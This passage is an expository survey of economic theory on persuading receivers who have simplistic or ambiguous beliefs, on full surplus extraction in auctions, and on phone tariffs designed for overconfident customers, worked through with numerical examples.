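A person can know how common each of two facts is and still have a wrong prior about how often they occur together. *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) studies a receiver who treats two related facts as independent. In its example, a company asks a consultant whether to go ahead with a project. The company cares only whether the project is profitable, and the consultant cares only whether it is sustainable. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the decision suits its concern and 0 otherwise.

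Of 100 projects, 15 are both profitable and sustainable, 15 are only profitable, 20 are only sustainable and 50 are neither. Without advice, the company cancels every project because 70 would lose money, and it is right 70% of the time. The consultant wants it to go ahead with all 35 sustainable projects. To make that advice credible, she also has to recommend a third of the projects that are only profitable, so that half of those she recommends make money. The company is still right 70% of the time, and the consultant gets the decision she wants 95% of the time.

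Now suppose the company knows that 30% of projects are profitable and 35% are sustainable, but assumes that the two are unrelated, so it expects only 10.5 projects in 100 to be both. This mistake makes the company harder to persuade, because it now thinks a sustainable project is less likely to be profitable. The consultant therefore has to recommend 72% of the projects that are profitable but not sustainable. The company is right 76% of the time, and the consultant gets her way 89% of the time.

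The mistake helps the company here because profit and sustainability go together more often than they would by chance. The company ignores this, so it underestimates how often its interests agree with the consultant's. Senkov and Kerman prove that, in general, the simple view helps the receiver if it makes him underestimate how often the two sides agree, and hurts him if it makes him overestimate it. One side's gain is the other's loss, though in some cases neither payoff changes because the consultant can already get everything she wants.

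The simple view can leave the receiver worse off than having no advice. Suppose that profitable projects tend to be unsustainable, so that out of 100 projects, 5 are both profitable and sustainable, 25 are only profitable, 35 are only sustainable and 35 are neither. A company that treats the two facts as independent expects 12 to be both and 28 to be only sustainable. The consultant can recommend every project that is both and 3/7 of those that are only sustainable, which the company takes to be 12 profitable projects and 12 unprofitable ones. It actually goes ahead with 5 profitable projects and 15 unprofitable ones, so its accuracy falls from 70% without advice to 60%. If the company never considers that the two facts might be related, records of past projects won't correct its mistake, whereas past records would correct a judge who was wrong only about the rate of guilt.

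### A judge with a set of priors

Suppose the judge isn't sure that 30% of defendants are guilty and follows the maxmin rule instead. Her set of priors runs from 10% to 30%, so it includes the true rate. When a defendant is flagged, she updates every prior in the set and picks the verdict with the better worst case. Assume for now that she can't decide by tossing a coin.

Let L and H be the lowest and highest prior odds of guilt in her set. After a flag, the odds become L/x and H/x. Convicting is right with a probability of at least L/(L + x), and acquitting is right with a probability of at least x/(H + x). She therefore convicts if

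L/(L + x) ≥ x/(H + x).

Multiplying out gives LH + Lx ≥ Lx + x², which reduces to

x ≤ √(LH).

Her lowest odds are 1/9 and her highest are 3/7, so the prosecutor can flag 22% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. With a true rate of 10%, her accuracy is 80%. The harm falls by about two thirds, from 29 points to 10.

She does much worse if her set runs from 20% to 40% and the true rate is 5%, because the prosecutor can then flag 41% of innocent defendants. Her accuracy is 61%. A Bayesian whose prior is 30% gets 59%, and a judge who sees no investigation gets 95%, so caution removes only about 5% of the harm.

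In both cases, she gives the same verdicts as a Bayesian whose prior odds are √(LH). The first set makes her act as if 18% of defendants were guilty, and the second as if 29% were. Her protection therefore depends on where the set lies, not on how wide it is. The ends of a set running from about 18% to 46% are half and double the odds of a 30% prior, so they cancel out, and the prosecutor can exploit her exactly as he exploits a Bayesian who believes 30%. If the set ran from 30% to 50%, he could flag 65% of innocent defendants, and she would be worse off than that Bayesian. She fears wrongful acquittals as well as wrongful convictions, and either verdict could be wrong after a flag.

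Bewley's rule from the first section works better because she can treat acquittal as the status quo. She then convicts only if every prior in her set favours conviction, which requires x to be no more than L. With the set from 10% to 30%, the prosecutor can flag only one innocent defendant in nine, and her accuracy stays at 90%. This presumption of innocence protects her from harm whenever the truth is in her set, and even with the set from 20% to 40% it removes nearly half of the harm. If conviction were the status quo, the prosecutor could raise x to H, and with the set from 10% to 30% she would be no better protected than the original Bayesian.

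A prosecutor needs to know only the highest false-flag rate at which a judge still convicts, not which of these rules she follows. He can find that rate by trial and error. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar search by a sender who sees only the receiver's actions and doesn't know how strongly she responds to evidence. In its example, an online marketplace warns merchants about fraud, and some merchants discount the warnings. The previous section's cautious search for an unknown prior works here too. The sender's loss again grows as log log T, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve slower growth.

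### Fixing a plan in advance

The maxmin judge could instead choose a complete plan before the investigation reports. If she plans to follow the flags, her accuracy is 1 − (1 − p)x when the rate of guilt is p, which is lowest at the bottom of her set. If she plans to acquit everyone, it is 1 − p, which is lowest at the top. Writing a for the lowest rate in the set and b for the highest, she follows the flags if 1 − (1 − a)x is at least 1 − b, or

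x ≤ b/(1 − a).

For the set from 10% to 30%, this limit is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. She allows only 22% when she updates each prior separately, so planning ahead makes her easier to exploit. If the true rate is 10%, her accuracy is 70%, while acquitting everyone would achieve 90%. Her plan guarantees only the 70% that acquitting everyone would achieve in the worst case, when 30% are guilty. For the set from 20% to 40%, the limit is 1/2, which is higher than even the Bayesian's.

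| Judge | Set 10–30%, true rate 10%: share of innocents flagged | Accuracy | Set 20–40%, true rate 5%: share of innocents flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | none | 90% | none | 95% |
| Bayesian with a prior of 30% | 43% | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Maxmin, updates each prior | 22% | 80% | 41% | 61% |
| Maxmin, plans in advance | 33% | 70% | 50% | 53% |
| Bewley's rule, acquittal as status quo | 11% | 90% | 25% | 76% |

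These maxmin figures change if the judge can randomise. With the first set and a false-flag rate of 3/7, a judge who updates each prior would be willing to toss a fair coin over each flagged defendant, and would be right 76% of the time. One who plans in advance would be willing to convict 70% of flagged defendants at random, and would be right 70% of the time. Randomising hedges against uncertainty about the rate of guilt, but neither judge gets back to 90% accuracy.

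### Ambiguous messages

So far the judge has been uncertain about the rate of guilt, and the prosecutor's investigation has been clear. The prosecutor might also create uncertainty on purpose, by making it unclear what his messages mean. Beauchêne, Li and Li study a maxmin receiver who has a single correct prior but faces such messages in *Ambiguous Persuasion* (working paper 2018, journal version 2019).

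In the paper's main example, a drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic. Suppose the brand-name drug costs $40 more, an ineffective drug does $100 of damage, and there is a 20% chance that the generic is ineffective. The physician prefers the generic, which does $20 of damage on average. With an ordinary study, the company could get her to prescribe the brand-name drug at most half the time. But it could instead sponsor a test that always reveals whether the generic works, and leave it unclear which of the two possible results means that it does. If the physician updates separately under each reading, then whichever result she sees, one reading implies that the generic is ineffective. If she also judges each drug by its worst case, she expects a $100 loss from the generic and always prescribes the brand-name drug. She pays $40 to avoid an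 average loss of $20, although her prior was correct.

The same trick works on a judge who updates under each reading and can't randomise. Suppose her 30% prior of guilt is correct. The prosecutor gives every defendant a red or a blue slip, using one of two codes, and she doesn't know which. Under the first code, red slips go to 12.5% of defendants, all of them guilty, and 20% of those with blue slips are guilty. The second code swaps the colours. A defendant with a slip of either colour is therefore certain to be guilty under one code and 20% likely to be guilty under the other. Convicting has at least a 20% chance of being right, while acquitting may have none, so she convicts everyone. She is right in 30% of cases, whereas with no slips she would have acquitted everyone and been right in 70%. A Bayesian who thought the two codes equally likely would ignore the slips and acquit.

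A sender who follows the maxmin rule himself might dislike the ambiguity he creates. Beauchêne and colleagues show that he can hedge against it with "synonyms", different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of posteriors. In their setup, a third party draws a ball from an Ellsberg urn to decide which test procedure applies. The sender can prepare two wordings of each message and link them to the balls in opposite ways, so that his preferred procedure almost always applies whichever ball is drawn. The receiver updates under each ball separately, without accounting for how rarely the second procedure applies, and so still considers both procedures after every message. In an example with three drugs, an ordinary study earns the company a payoff of 1/2, while an ambiguous one can earn it a payoff as close to 2/3 as it likes.

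The receiver loses in these examples because she abandons the plan she would have chosen at the outset. Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion*, lets her choose a plan before any message arrives and keep to it. The judge with the coloured slips then ignores them, because acquitting everyone gives her 70% accuracy under either code. Cheng proves that if both sides follow the maxmin rule and the receiver plans ahead, the sender never gains from ambiguous messages. Her best plan against a set of possible tests is also her best plan against some single test in the set. A maxmin sender values the set at no more than he would get from that test, so he does at least as well by using that test openly.

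The right model depends on whether people keep to their plans. Cheng points out that they sometimes have to, as when a contract fixes in advance what happens in each case. Someone who expects to be inconsistent can also delegate the decision or program an algorithm to make it. In a laboratory experiment he describes, Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva offered people a choice between a known and an uncertain option and gave them a message that could mean either of two things. Most chose the option that was best when judged before the message arrived. Against such people, a sender who relied on ambiguity could do worse than one who used an ordinary test.

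Cheng's first paper also states that the result holds when the judge is unsure about the prior as well as the messages. Cheng is more cautious in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, a note from August 2025. When the judge has a set of priors, the worst case she guards against may be a blend of different priors combined with different tests. There may be no single test that reproduces this blend, so the original argument doesn't carry over directly. The note proves that the prosecutor gains nothing when there are two states and two actions, provided that the judge plans ahead and can randomise, and that the prosecutor follows the maxmin rule with the same set of priors. It leaves larger problems open.

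A sender who is less cautious than the maxmin rule requires can gain in some cases. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, a paper they revised in November 2026, use a milder model of ambiguity aversion. The receiver attaches a probability μ to each possible test but values the uncertain mixture at

φ⁻¹(Σ μ φ(u)),

where u is her expected payoff under each test and φ is a concave function. The more concave φ is, the more she dislikes not knowing which test applies, with the maxmin rule as the limit. She again has a single prior and keeps to her plan.

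In this model too, the sender never gains if the receiver has only two actions. To gain, he would need a test whose recommendations she would not follow if she knew he was using it, but which was still more useful to her than a test she would follow. With two actions, the only ways to depart from the best response are to ignore the information or to do the opposite of what it recommends, and more information can't make up for either. A prosecutor therefore can't use ambiguity against a judge who keeps to her plan.

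With three actions, an agent can make some use of information without fully best responding. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a regulator designs a stress test for banks and an investor acts on the results. The banks are equally likely to be weak or sound. Each cell below gives the regulator's payoff and then the investor's.

| Investor's choice | Banks weak | Banks sound |
|---|---|---|
| First productive investment | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
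| Second productive investment | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Speculation | −4, 2 | −4, −4 |

If the investor learned that the banks were weak, she would speculate. With its best ordinary test, the regulator recommends the first investment whenever the banks are weak and a quarter of the time when they are sound. After that recommendation, the banks still have a 20% chance of being sound, just enough to stop her speculating. The regulator and the investor each get 1.25 on average.

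The regulator can instead use an ambiguous draw to choose between a fully informative test and one that always recommends the first investment. If the investor follows the advice, each side gets 1.5 from the informative test and 0.5 from the other. An ambiguity-averse investor acts as if the worse test were more likely than it is, because she gives each test a weight proportional to μ × φ′(u), where φ′ is the slope of φ. If φ(u) is ln(u + 5), she treats a 78% chance of the informative test as if it were 75%, which makes the draw equivalent to the ordinary test. She therefore still follows the advice, and the average payoff rises to 1.28 for both. Even after allowing for her dislike of ambiguity, she is slightly better off.

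Cheng and colleagues find the same mutual gain in a class of problems that includes a seller with several products. The buyer buys a product only if the probability that it is the right one for her passes a threshold above one half, and otherwise buys nothing. If there are at least two products and her prior is far enough below the thresholds, a seller who doesn't mind ambiguity gains from it for almost all payoffs. If the thresholds and the buyer's stakes are the same for each product, he gains whenever he prefers selling one product to selling another. The buyer also gains if she is averse to ambiguity but follows a rule milder than maxmin. If she follows maxmin, the seller can get close to his best payoff while leaving her no benefit from the communication, although a buyer who keeps to her plan never does worse than with no communication.

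If a buyer updates message by message and doesn't keep to a plan, whether the seller can gain from ambiguity depends on which option is safe, meaning that it has the same value in every state. Ambiguity never helps him if the safe option is buying nothing. If it is one of his products, as the brand-name drug was, he can gain when she is averse enough to ambiguity, and she may end up worse off than if he had said nothing. Cheng and colleagues show that when the buyer does keep to her plan, the seller gains nothing from ambiguity if she is aware that he knows in advance which test the draw will select.

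## An auctioneer who knows what each bidder believes about the others

A seller can profit from what buyers already believe without telling them anything new, whereas the prosecutor and the drug company profited by deciding what the agent learned. He does this by building bets about the other buyers into the prices he offers each one. If he designs the bets well, each buyer pays exactly what the goods are worth to her, even though only she knows that value.

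### Why private information normally earns a profit

Suppose a dealer has two copies of a print, which are worth nothing to him, and two bidders want one each. A print is worth $10 to a high bidder and $6 to a low bidder, and each bidder is equally likely to be high or low. Each bidder knows her own value, and the dealer knows neither. He would like to charge a high bidder $10 and a low bidder $6. But if he asks the bidders which they are and charges accordingly, both will claim to be low.

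The dealer's best fixed price is $6, because both bidders buy and he earns $12. At $10 only high bidders buy, and he earns $10 on average. A high bidder therefore keeps $4, which economists call an information rent because she gets it only if the dealer doesn't know her value.

### Betting on the other bidder's value

*Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which a seller can take this rent away. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) identifies exactly which auctions allow it. The answer depends on whether a bidder's own value affects what she believes about the others.

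Suppose the two bidders' values tend to agree, perhaps because both hope to resell. Both values are high 40% of the time, both are low 40% of the time, and they differ 20% of the time. A high bidder then correctly believes that the other bidder is high with probability 0.8, and a low bidder correctly puts that probability at 0.2.

The dealer offers two contracts, and each bidder picks one without seeing the other's choice. The first contract costs $10 and is meant for high bidders. The second is meant for low bidders, and its price depends on what the other bidder picks. It costs a if the other bidder picks the high contract and b if she picks the low one. The dealer wants the low contract to cost a low bidder $6 on average and a high bidder $10:

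0.2a + 0.8b = 6

0.8a + 0.2b = 10

The solution is a = $11.33 and b = $4.67. A low bidder pays her full value on average, and a high bidder gains nothing by pretending to be low. The dealer can make pretending strictly worse for a high bidder by changing the payments to $12 and $4.50, which still cost a low bidder $6 on average but would cost a high bidder $10.50. The dealer now earns $16 on average, the entire value of the prints.

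The low contract amounts to a price of $6 plus a side bet, in which the bidder pays $5.33 if the other bidder is high and receives $1.33 if the other bidder is low. The bet is fair at the low bidder's odds, but at the high bidder's odds it loses $4 on average, exactly what the high bidder would gain by buying the print for $6.

The bidders' beliefs are correct and they break even on average, so the auctioneer extracts their surplus without harming them, although a bidder with a wrong belief could lose money on the same bet.

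The method also works if the dealer has only one print. He can hold a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so each bidder does best by bidding her true value. A high bidder makes $4 when the other bidder is low, or 80 cents on average, and a low bidder makes nothing. Before the auction, the dealer has each bidder agree to pay an entry fee of $1.07 if the other bids $10, and to receive 27 cents if the other bids $6. This costs a high bidder 80 cents on average and a low bidder nothing. Because the fee does not depend on her own bid, bidding her true value is still best whatever the other bidder does.

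### The condition on beliefs

In general, bidders can be of many types, each with its own value and its own belief about the outcomes that the seller can bet on. Full extraction is possible, whatever the values, if no type's belief is a mixture of the other types' beliefs. Writing π(t) for the belief of type t, the condition is that for every t,

π(t) ≠ Σ μ(s) π(s), summing over the types s other than t,

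for any weights μ(s) that are at least zero and add up to one. This condition is called convex independence.

The standard proof, which Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021) set out in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, is also a recipe for writing the contracts. If type t's belief is not a mixture of the others, there is some bet that breaks even for type t and loses money on average for every other type. The seller charges type t her value v(t) plus a multiple α of this bet. She still pays v(t) on average. Another type s who took the contract would pay v(t) plus α times her average loss on the bet, which is more than her own value when

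α > (v(s) − v(t)) / (average loss of type s on the bet).

In the example, the bet loses $4 if the other bidder is high and pays $1 if she is low. On average, a low bidder breaks even on this bet and a high bidder loses $3. A high bidder would gain $4 by pretending to be low, so the dealer multiplies the bet by 4/3 to raise the average loss to $4.

To see why mixtures cause trouble, add a third type who values a print at $7 and whose belief is halfway between those of the other two types. Any contract's average cost to her is then halfway between its average costs to them. A contract that deters both of them must cost a low bidder at least $6 on average and a high bidder at least $10, so it costs her at least $8 and she refuses it.

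Such cases are rare if the seller can bet on at least as many outcomes as there are types. With three types and three outcomes, each belief is a point in a triangle, and three points chosen at random almost never lie on a straight line. The correlation between bidders can also be arbitrarily weak. If the two beliefs in the example were 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the dealer could still take everything. Under the low contract, a bidder would pay $108 if the other bidder was high and receive $92 if the other was low.

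With infinitely many types, the seller can make each bidder's profit as small as he likes but may not be able to reduce it to zero. Lopomo and colleagues give an example in which he can't, even with infinitely many contracts, because some types' beliefs are so close together that no finite stake separates them all.

### Objections to full extraction

The theory implies that private information is usually worthless to the people who have it, and that sellers should usually offer complicated bets. Neither seems true of real markets, so economists have looked for assumptions in the theory that those markets violate.

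One assumption is that bidders can pay whatever the contract demands. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) credits Jacques Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or are risk-averse. If the dealer cannot collect more than $8 from anyone who takes the low contract, he does best by charging $8 when the other bidder is high and $5.50 when the other bidder is low. A low bidder still pays $6 on average, but a high bidder who took the same contract would pay $7.50 on average. The dealer therefore can't charge a high bidder more than $7.50, and she keeps $2.50.

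Risk-averse bidders want compensation for taking a fair bet. If bidders weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the dealer has to lower the payments in the low contract to $10.80 and $3.60. He then earns only $5.04 on average from a low bidder, who is no happier than before because the discount only makes up for the risk.

Bidders can also collude. Two high bidders who agree to take the low contract pay $4.67 each. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because the only alternative is to pay $10.

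Economists also disagree about how common the necessary beliefs are. Zvika Neeman pointed out in 2004 that full extraction fails if two types have different values but the same belief. Any bet costs both of them the same on average, so the seller can't use it to tell them apart. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argued that if a convex family of priors contains at least one prior with two such types, typical priors in the family do not allow full extraction. A family is convex if any blend of two of its priors also belongs to it. When a prior that allows full extraction is blended with one that includes two such types, the blend includes them too, so full extraction fails.

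Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong reached the opposite conclusion in 2013, using a different definition of "typical". They showed that a mechanism that takes nearly everything under one prior also does so under all sufficiently similar priors. Heifetz and Neeman's definition resembles a measure of volume, while Chen and Xiong's depends on which priors are close to one another. The two results are compatible because a set of priors can be large by one definition and tiny by the other. Mixing in 1% of a prior that prevents full extraction is enough to prevent it, but may cost the seller very little. Chen and Xiong's result is more relevant to a bidder who wants to know how much she will keep, and it suggests she may keep very little.

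### Bidders with a set of beliefs

The dealer's contracts depend on knowing the bidders' beliefs exactly. If a low bidder believed the other bidder was high with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2, she would expect to lose $6.07 on the low contract and would refuse it. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2020), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, study a seller who knows only that each type's belief lies in some set and wants contracts that work for every belief in it. The set can represent the seller's ignorance of a bidder's single belief, or ambiguity in the mind of a bidder who follows Bewley's rule and accepts a contract only if it is better than refusing under every belief in the set.

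Suppose a low bidder thinks the chance that the other bidder is high is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and a high bidder thinks it is somewhere from 0.7 to 0.9. The low contract looks most expensive to a low bidder at 0.3, where it must cost no more than $6. It looks least expensive to a high bidder at 0.7, where it must cost at least $10 to keep her from choosing it. Payments of $13 if the other bidder is high and $3 if she is low satisfy both conditions. A high bidder keeps nothing, but if the true chance for a low bidder is still 0.2, she pays $5 on average and keeps $1. Lopomo and colleagues still call this full extraction, because their definition requires only that the contract cost a bidder her full value under at least one belief in her set.

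The low bidder's gain depends on the dealer having to deter a high bidder under every belief. If the bidders follow the maxmin rule instead, a high bidder judges the low contract by its highest average cost, which occurs at a belief of 0.9. This makes her more reluctant to pretend to be a low bidder, so the dealer needs a smaller bet. He can set the payments at $10.67 and $4, which leave a low bidder only 67 cents on average.

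Ambiguity protects bidders better if their sets of beliefs overlap. Suppose a low bidder's set runs from 0.1 to 0.6 and a high bidder's from 0.4 to 0.9, so both consider a chance of 0.5 possible. At that belief, the contract meant for low bidders would have to cost at most $6 for a low bidder to accept it and at least $10 for a high bidder to refuse it. No contract can do both, so the dealer can't extract the full surplus. Lopomo and colleagues also prove that the seller has to offer two types the same contract if they share a rich enough set of beliefs and each type's own contract must be the cheapest for her under all her beliefs. In this example, the dealer can do no better than to charge everyone $6, so a high bidder keeps her $4.

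With these overlapping sets, the dealer can still satisfy the definition of full extraction if the bidders follow the maxmin rule. He charges $11.33 for the low contract if the other bidder is high and pays out $2 if the other bidder is low. Under the least favorable probabilities in her set, a low bidder expects to pay $6. But under the true probabilities she pays only 67 cents on average, so the dealer would earn more by charging both bidders $6.

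| Bidders' beliefs and decision rule | Low contract if the other is high | Low contract if the other is low | Low bidder keeps | High bidder keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single beliefs, 0.2 and 0.8 | $11.33 | $4.67 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9, must work for every belief | $13 | $3 | $1 | $0 |
| 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9, maxmin | $10.67 | $4 | $0.67 | $0 |
| 0.1–0.6 and 0.4–0.9, either rule | $6 | $6 | $0 | $4 |

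As with the judge, Bewley's rule protects a bidder only if the status quo is the safe choice, which here means not buying. Lopomo and colleagues also consider a bidder who will accept any option that no alternative beats under every one of her beliefs. The dealer can then choose one belief from each set, such as 0.2 and 0.8, and return to the original payments of $11.33 and $4.67, even if the sets overlap. A low bidder who thought the chance might be 0.3 would, under that belief, expect to pay $6.67 on average for a $6 print, but the contract is worth taking under some of her other beliefs.

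Lopomo and colleagues conclude that full extraction is neither generically possible nor generically impossible when types have sets of beliefs. Full extraction works if the sets are small and far enough apart, and it still works after slight changes to all the sets. It fails if one type's set contains all the others, and it can keep failing after any slight change. In the dealer's example, suppose each bidder puts weight 1 − ε on her original belief and weight ε on any belief at all. The two sets stay apart until ε reaches 37.5%, so it takes a good deal of ambiguity to defeat the dealer.

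The auctioneer can also write contracts that work when the bidders' sets of beliefs differ slightly from his estimate. He does this by charging slightly less on average and raising the stakes of the side bet, and these contracts still leave the bidders almost nothing.

### A falling price that exploits caution

Ambiguity-averse bidders can also lose a profit that Bayesians would keep. Bose and Daripa (2009), in *A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity*, consider bidders who can infer nothing about each other's values from their own. Side bets are useless against Bayesians in this setting, because all types have the same belief and would value any bet equally.

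Suppose the dealer has one print and two bidders, each of whom may value it at anything from $0 to $100, with all values equally likely. An ambiguity-averse bidder gives this distribution a weight of 1 − ε and gives the remaining ε to any other distribution. She follows the maxmin rule and updates each prior separately. The dealer then runs a modified Dutch auction, one in which the price starts high and falls:

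1. He publishes a list of falling prices, separated by small steps, and commits to it.
2. At each price, he picks one of the bidders at random and offers her the print in secret.
3. If she refuses, he offers it to the other bidder at the same price, also in secret.
4. If both refuse, he moves to the next price.

A bidder who accepts an offer at price p gets a certain profit of v − p, where v is her value. If she waits, the price will fall by some small amount Δ, but the other bidder may buy the print first. In her worst case, the whole weight of ε falls on that possibility, so she values waiting for the next price at

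(1 − ε) × H × (v − p + Δ),

where H is the probability, under her main distribution, that she will get the next offer.

With ε at 20% and steps of 50 cents, waiting puts at least a fifth of her current profit at risk, and the lower price adds at most 40 cents to her expected profit. She therefore buys at once if her profit is more than $2. The dealer can lower this threshold by using smaller steps, because she thinks she is just as likely to lose the print by waiting for a small price cut as for a large one. He can thus sell to nearly every buyer at just below what the print is worth to her.

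A Bayesian who faces the same prices knows that the other bidder is unlikely to buy within the next small step. Smaller steps reduce both the risk of waiting and the gain from it. With very small steps, she waits until the price has fallen to about half her value.

In Bose and Daripa's example, ε is 20%, the first price is $95, and each later price is about 50 cents lower. A bidder who values the print at $100 accepts the first offer and keeps $5, the most any buyer keeps. The first seven prices reach only bidders with values of $92 or more, and it would take about 560 prices to reach everyone with a value above $5. In the seller's best one-shot auction for such bidders, which Bose had earlier worked out with Emre Ozdenoren and Andreas Pape, the bidder with a value of $100 would keep about $32. A Bayesian with the same value would keep $37.50 on average in the seller's best auction for Bayesians.

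The falling price works because the bidder judges waiting differently once she receives an offer. In a simplified example of Bose and Daripa's, she would make a profit of $10 by accepting the current price and $15 by buying at the next. Her chance of receiving the current offer is 11% under one of her two priors and 20% under the other. Her chance of still being able to buy at the next price is 10% under both. Before the auction begins, planning to accept the current offer is worth $1.10 in the worst case and planning to wait is worth $1.50, so she prefers to wait. When the offer arrives, accepting is worth $10 for certain. Waiting now has only a 50% chance of success under the second prior, so it is worth $7.50 in the worst case, and she accepts.

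She would therefore pay for a way to bind herself to her first plan. Bidders in the model foresee that they will abandon their first plans but can't prevent it. The same weakness cost the agent with the coin and the urn $8 in the first section. Here the bidder still buys below her value, so she suffers extraction rather than harm. Bewley's rule would have the reverse effect on a bidder who treated waiting as the status quo. She would buy only if buying now was better under every prior, including those in which the other bidder has little interest in the print, so she would wait longer than a Bayesian.

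Several objections to Cremer and McLean's contracts do not apply to this auction. No bidder pays more than the print is worth to her, so limited liability is no obstacle. Bose and Daripa say the result also holds under risk aversion. The dealer needs only a lower bound on ε and doesn't have to know the bidders' main distribution.

For the dealer to take almost everything, a bidder who accepts an offer must be sure of her profit. If he made each offer to both bidders at once and chose randomly between them when both accepted, the payoff from accepting would be ambiguous too, and he could no longer take almost everything. The bidder's set of priors must also include distributions that make the other bidder very likely to buy at the next price, however small the price step. If she considers only finitely many distributions, her fear of losing the print shrinks as the step gets smaller, as a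 Bayesian's does, and she keeps some profit.

A seller may be able to do the same to other agents who depart from expected utility. *Information Without Rents* (Rivera Mora and Strack, 2025) studies agents who, like Bose and Daripa's bidders, foresee their own later choices. For expected-utility maximisers, the revelation principle holds: anything a seller can achieve with a sequence of offers, he can also achieve by asking them once for their private information and giving them a reason to answer honestly. Rivera Mora and Strack prove that the principle fails if even one type is not an expected-utility maximiser. By choosing at random among sequences of offers, the seller can then achieve outcomes that no one-shot procedure can. In many such settings he can take the whole surplus, though not from types with concave preferences, who value a random mixture of two options at least as highly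 as the average of their separate values.

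## A phone company and customers who misjudge their own use

The auctioneer in the previous section offered bets that were fair to the bidders who took them, because the bidders had correct beliefs about one another. When buyers have wrong beliefs, a seller can build unfair bets into his prices and the buyers will accept them. The bets can even be about something the buyer seems best placed to judge, such as how much she will use her phone.

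### The bet inside a contract

Suppose a company offers a customer a discount of d today, and in return she promises to pay t later if a certain event happens. She thinks the event has probability p, so she accepts if d is more than pt. The company thinks it has probability q, so it makes the offer if d is less than qt. Both conditions can hold only if p is lower than q, so the two sides make the deal only when they disagree, and each expects to profit at the other's expense. If the company is right, it gains qt − d on average and she loses the same amount. If the discount is halfway between pt and qt, the side whose probability is closer to the truth gains on average.

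*Overconfident Consumers in the Marketplace* (Grubb 2015), a survey of research on such contracts, gives the example of a customer who will certainly use a service but thinks the chance is only 50%. If the company raises the price per use by $1 and lowers the fixed fee by $1, she pays the same total but thinks the contract has become 50 cents cheaper.

In an invented example, a customer is sure she will use 300 minutes a month. She actually uses either 100 or 500, with equal probability, so she is right about her average but wrong about how much her use varies. One company charges 10 cents a minute, which would cost her $30 a month on average. A second company offers 300 minutes for $25 and charges 40 cents for each minute after that. She chooses the second company, expecting to save $5 a month, but she pays $25 in a light month and $105 in a heavy one. That averages $65, or $35 more than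 she would have paid the first company.

Compared with paying 10 cents a minute, the $25 plan is a bet that wins her $5 if she uses exactly 300 minutes, and loses her $15 if she uses 100 and $55 if she uses 500. She thinks she can't lose, but she loses an average of $35 a month. This is harm and not just extraction, because she could have had the cheaper 10-cent plan. Each extra cent on the charge for further minutes would add $1 to her average bill without changing the bill she expects. The company can't raise that charge without limit, because at some price she would stop making the extra calls.

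A customer who is certain she will use 300 minutes has a misspecified model, but the plan also works on a customer who only has a wrong prior. If she gave her true pattern of use a 5% probability, she would expect to pay $27 and would still sign. She would then correct her belief after the first bill, if she read it and took it as evidence about later months.

### Free minutes followed by steep charges

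A three-part tariff consists of a fee, an allowance and a charge for use beyond the allowance. Car leases often have this form, such as a fixed price for 36,000 miles and 15 cents for each additional mile. *Selling to Overconfident Consumers* (Grubb, 2009) explains these tariffs as a response to customers whose prior over their own future use is too narrow. Psychologists have found that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the answer to a difficult question, the answer falls outside it 30% to 40% of the time. People also tend to assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones. The company can learn from its existing customers' bills how widely use varies, so it doesn't have to understand any one customer better than she understands herself.

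In Grubb's simplest example, a phone company spends $50 on each customer plus 5 cents a minute. Customers value each minute at 45 cents until they have talked enough, and place no value on further minutes. They reach that point after 100, 400 or 700 minutes, with equal chance. If they know these odds, a monopolist earns the most by charging 5 cents a minute plus a fixed fee of $160, which equals their expected benefit after the per-minute charge. Its profit is $110 per customer. If they are all certain they will use 400 minutes, it earns more by charging a fixed fee of $180 that includes 400 minutes, and 45 cents for each minute after that. Its profit rises to $155, and the customers, who expected to break even, lose $45 on average.

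The company earns an extra $45 per customer because customers misjudge their use in two ways. They are sure they will use minutes 101 to 400, but only two thirds of them will. Making those minutes free is worth $15 to each customer and costs the company an average of $10 in lost revenue, so the company can add $15 to the fee and gain $5. Customers are also sure they won't use minutes 401 to 700, but a third of them will. The company can therefore raise the price of those minutes from 5 to 45 cents without deterring anyone from signing up, which brings in an average of $40 more per customer.

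Grubb's general model lets demand take any strength θ. F(θ) is the true probability that demand turns out no stronger than θ, and F*(θ) is the probability the customer gives to this. For a minute that she would use only if her demand reached θ, the company's best price is usually

price = c + k × (F*(θ) − F(θ)) / f(θ), or zero if this is negative,

where c is the cost of the minute, f is the true density of demand, and k is how fast her value for that minute rises with θ. The difference F* − F is the true chance that demand exceeds θ minus the chance she gives it. The company therefore charges more than cost for minutes she is likelier to use than she thinks, and less than cost for minutes she is less likely to use than she thinks. A customer with too narrow a prior makes the first mistake about high use and the second about low use. The price stops at zero because if the company paid customers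 to talk, they could leave the line open and collect the money. When calls cost the company almost nothing, the result is a block of free minutes followed by a charge.

Competition does not remove the bet, because a company that simply charged its costs would lose overconfident customers to a rival that offered the bet. In Grubb's model, competing companies set the same prices per minute as a monopolist and lower only the fixed fee, which falls from $180 to $25 in the example above. Customers expect to come out $155 ahead and actually come out $110 ahead. Customers with correct beliefs would also come out $110 ahead under competition, but this exact match is specific to the example. In general, overconfident customers do worse than customers with correct beliefs under perfect competition, because the distorted prices lead them to make the wrong number of calls.

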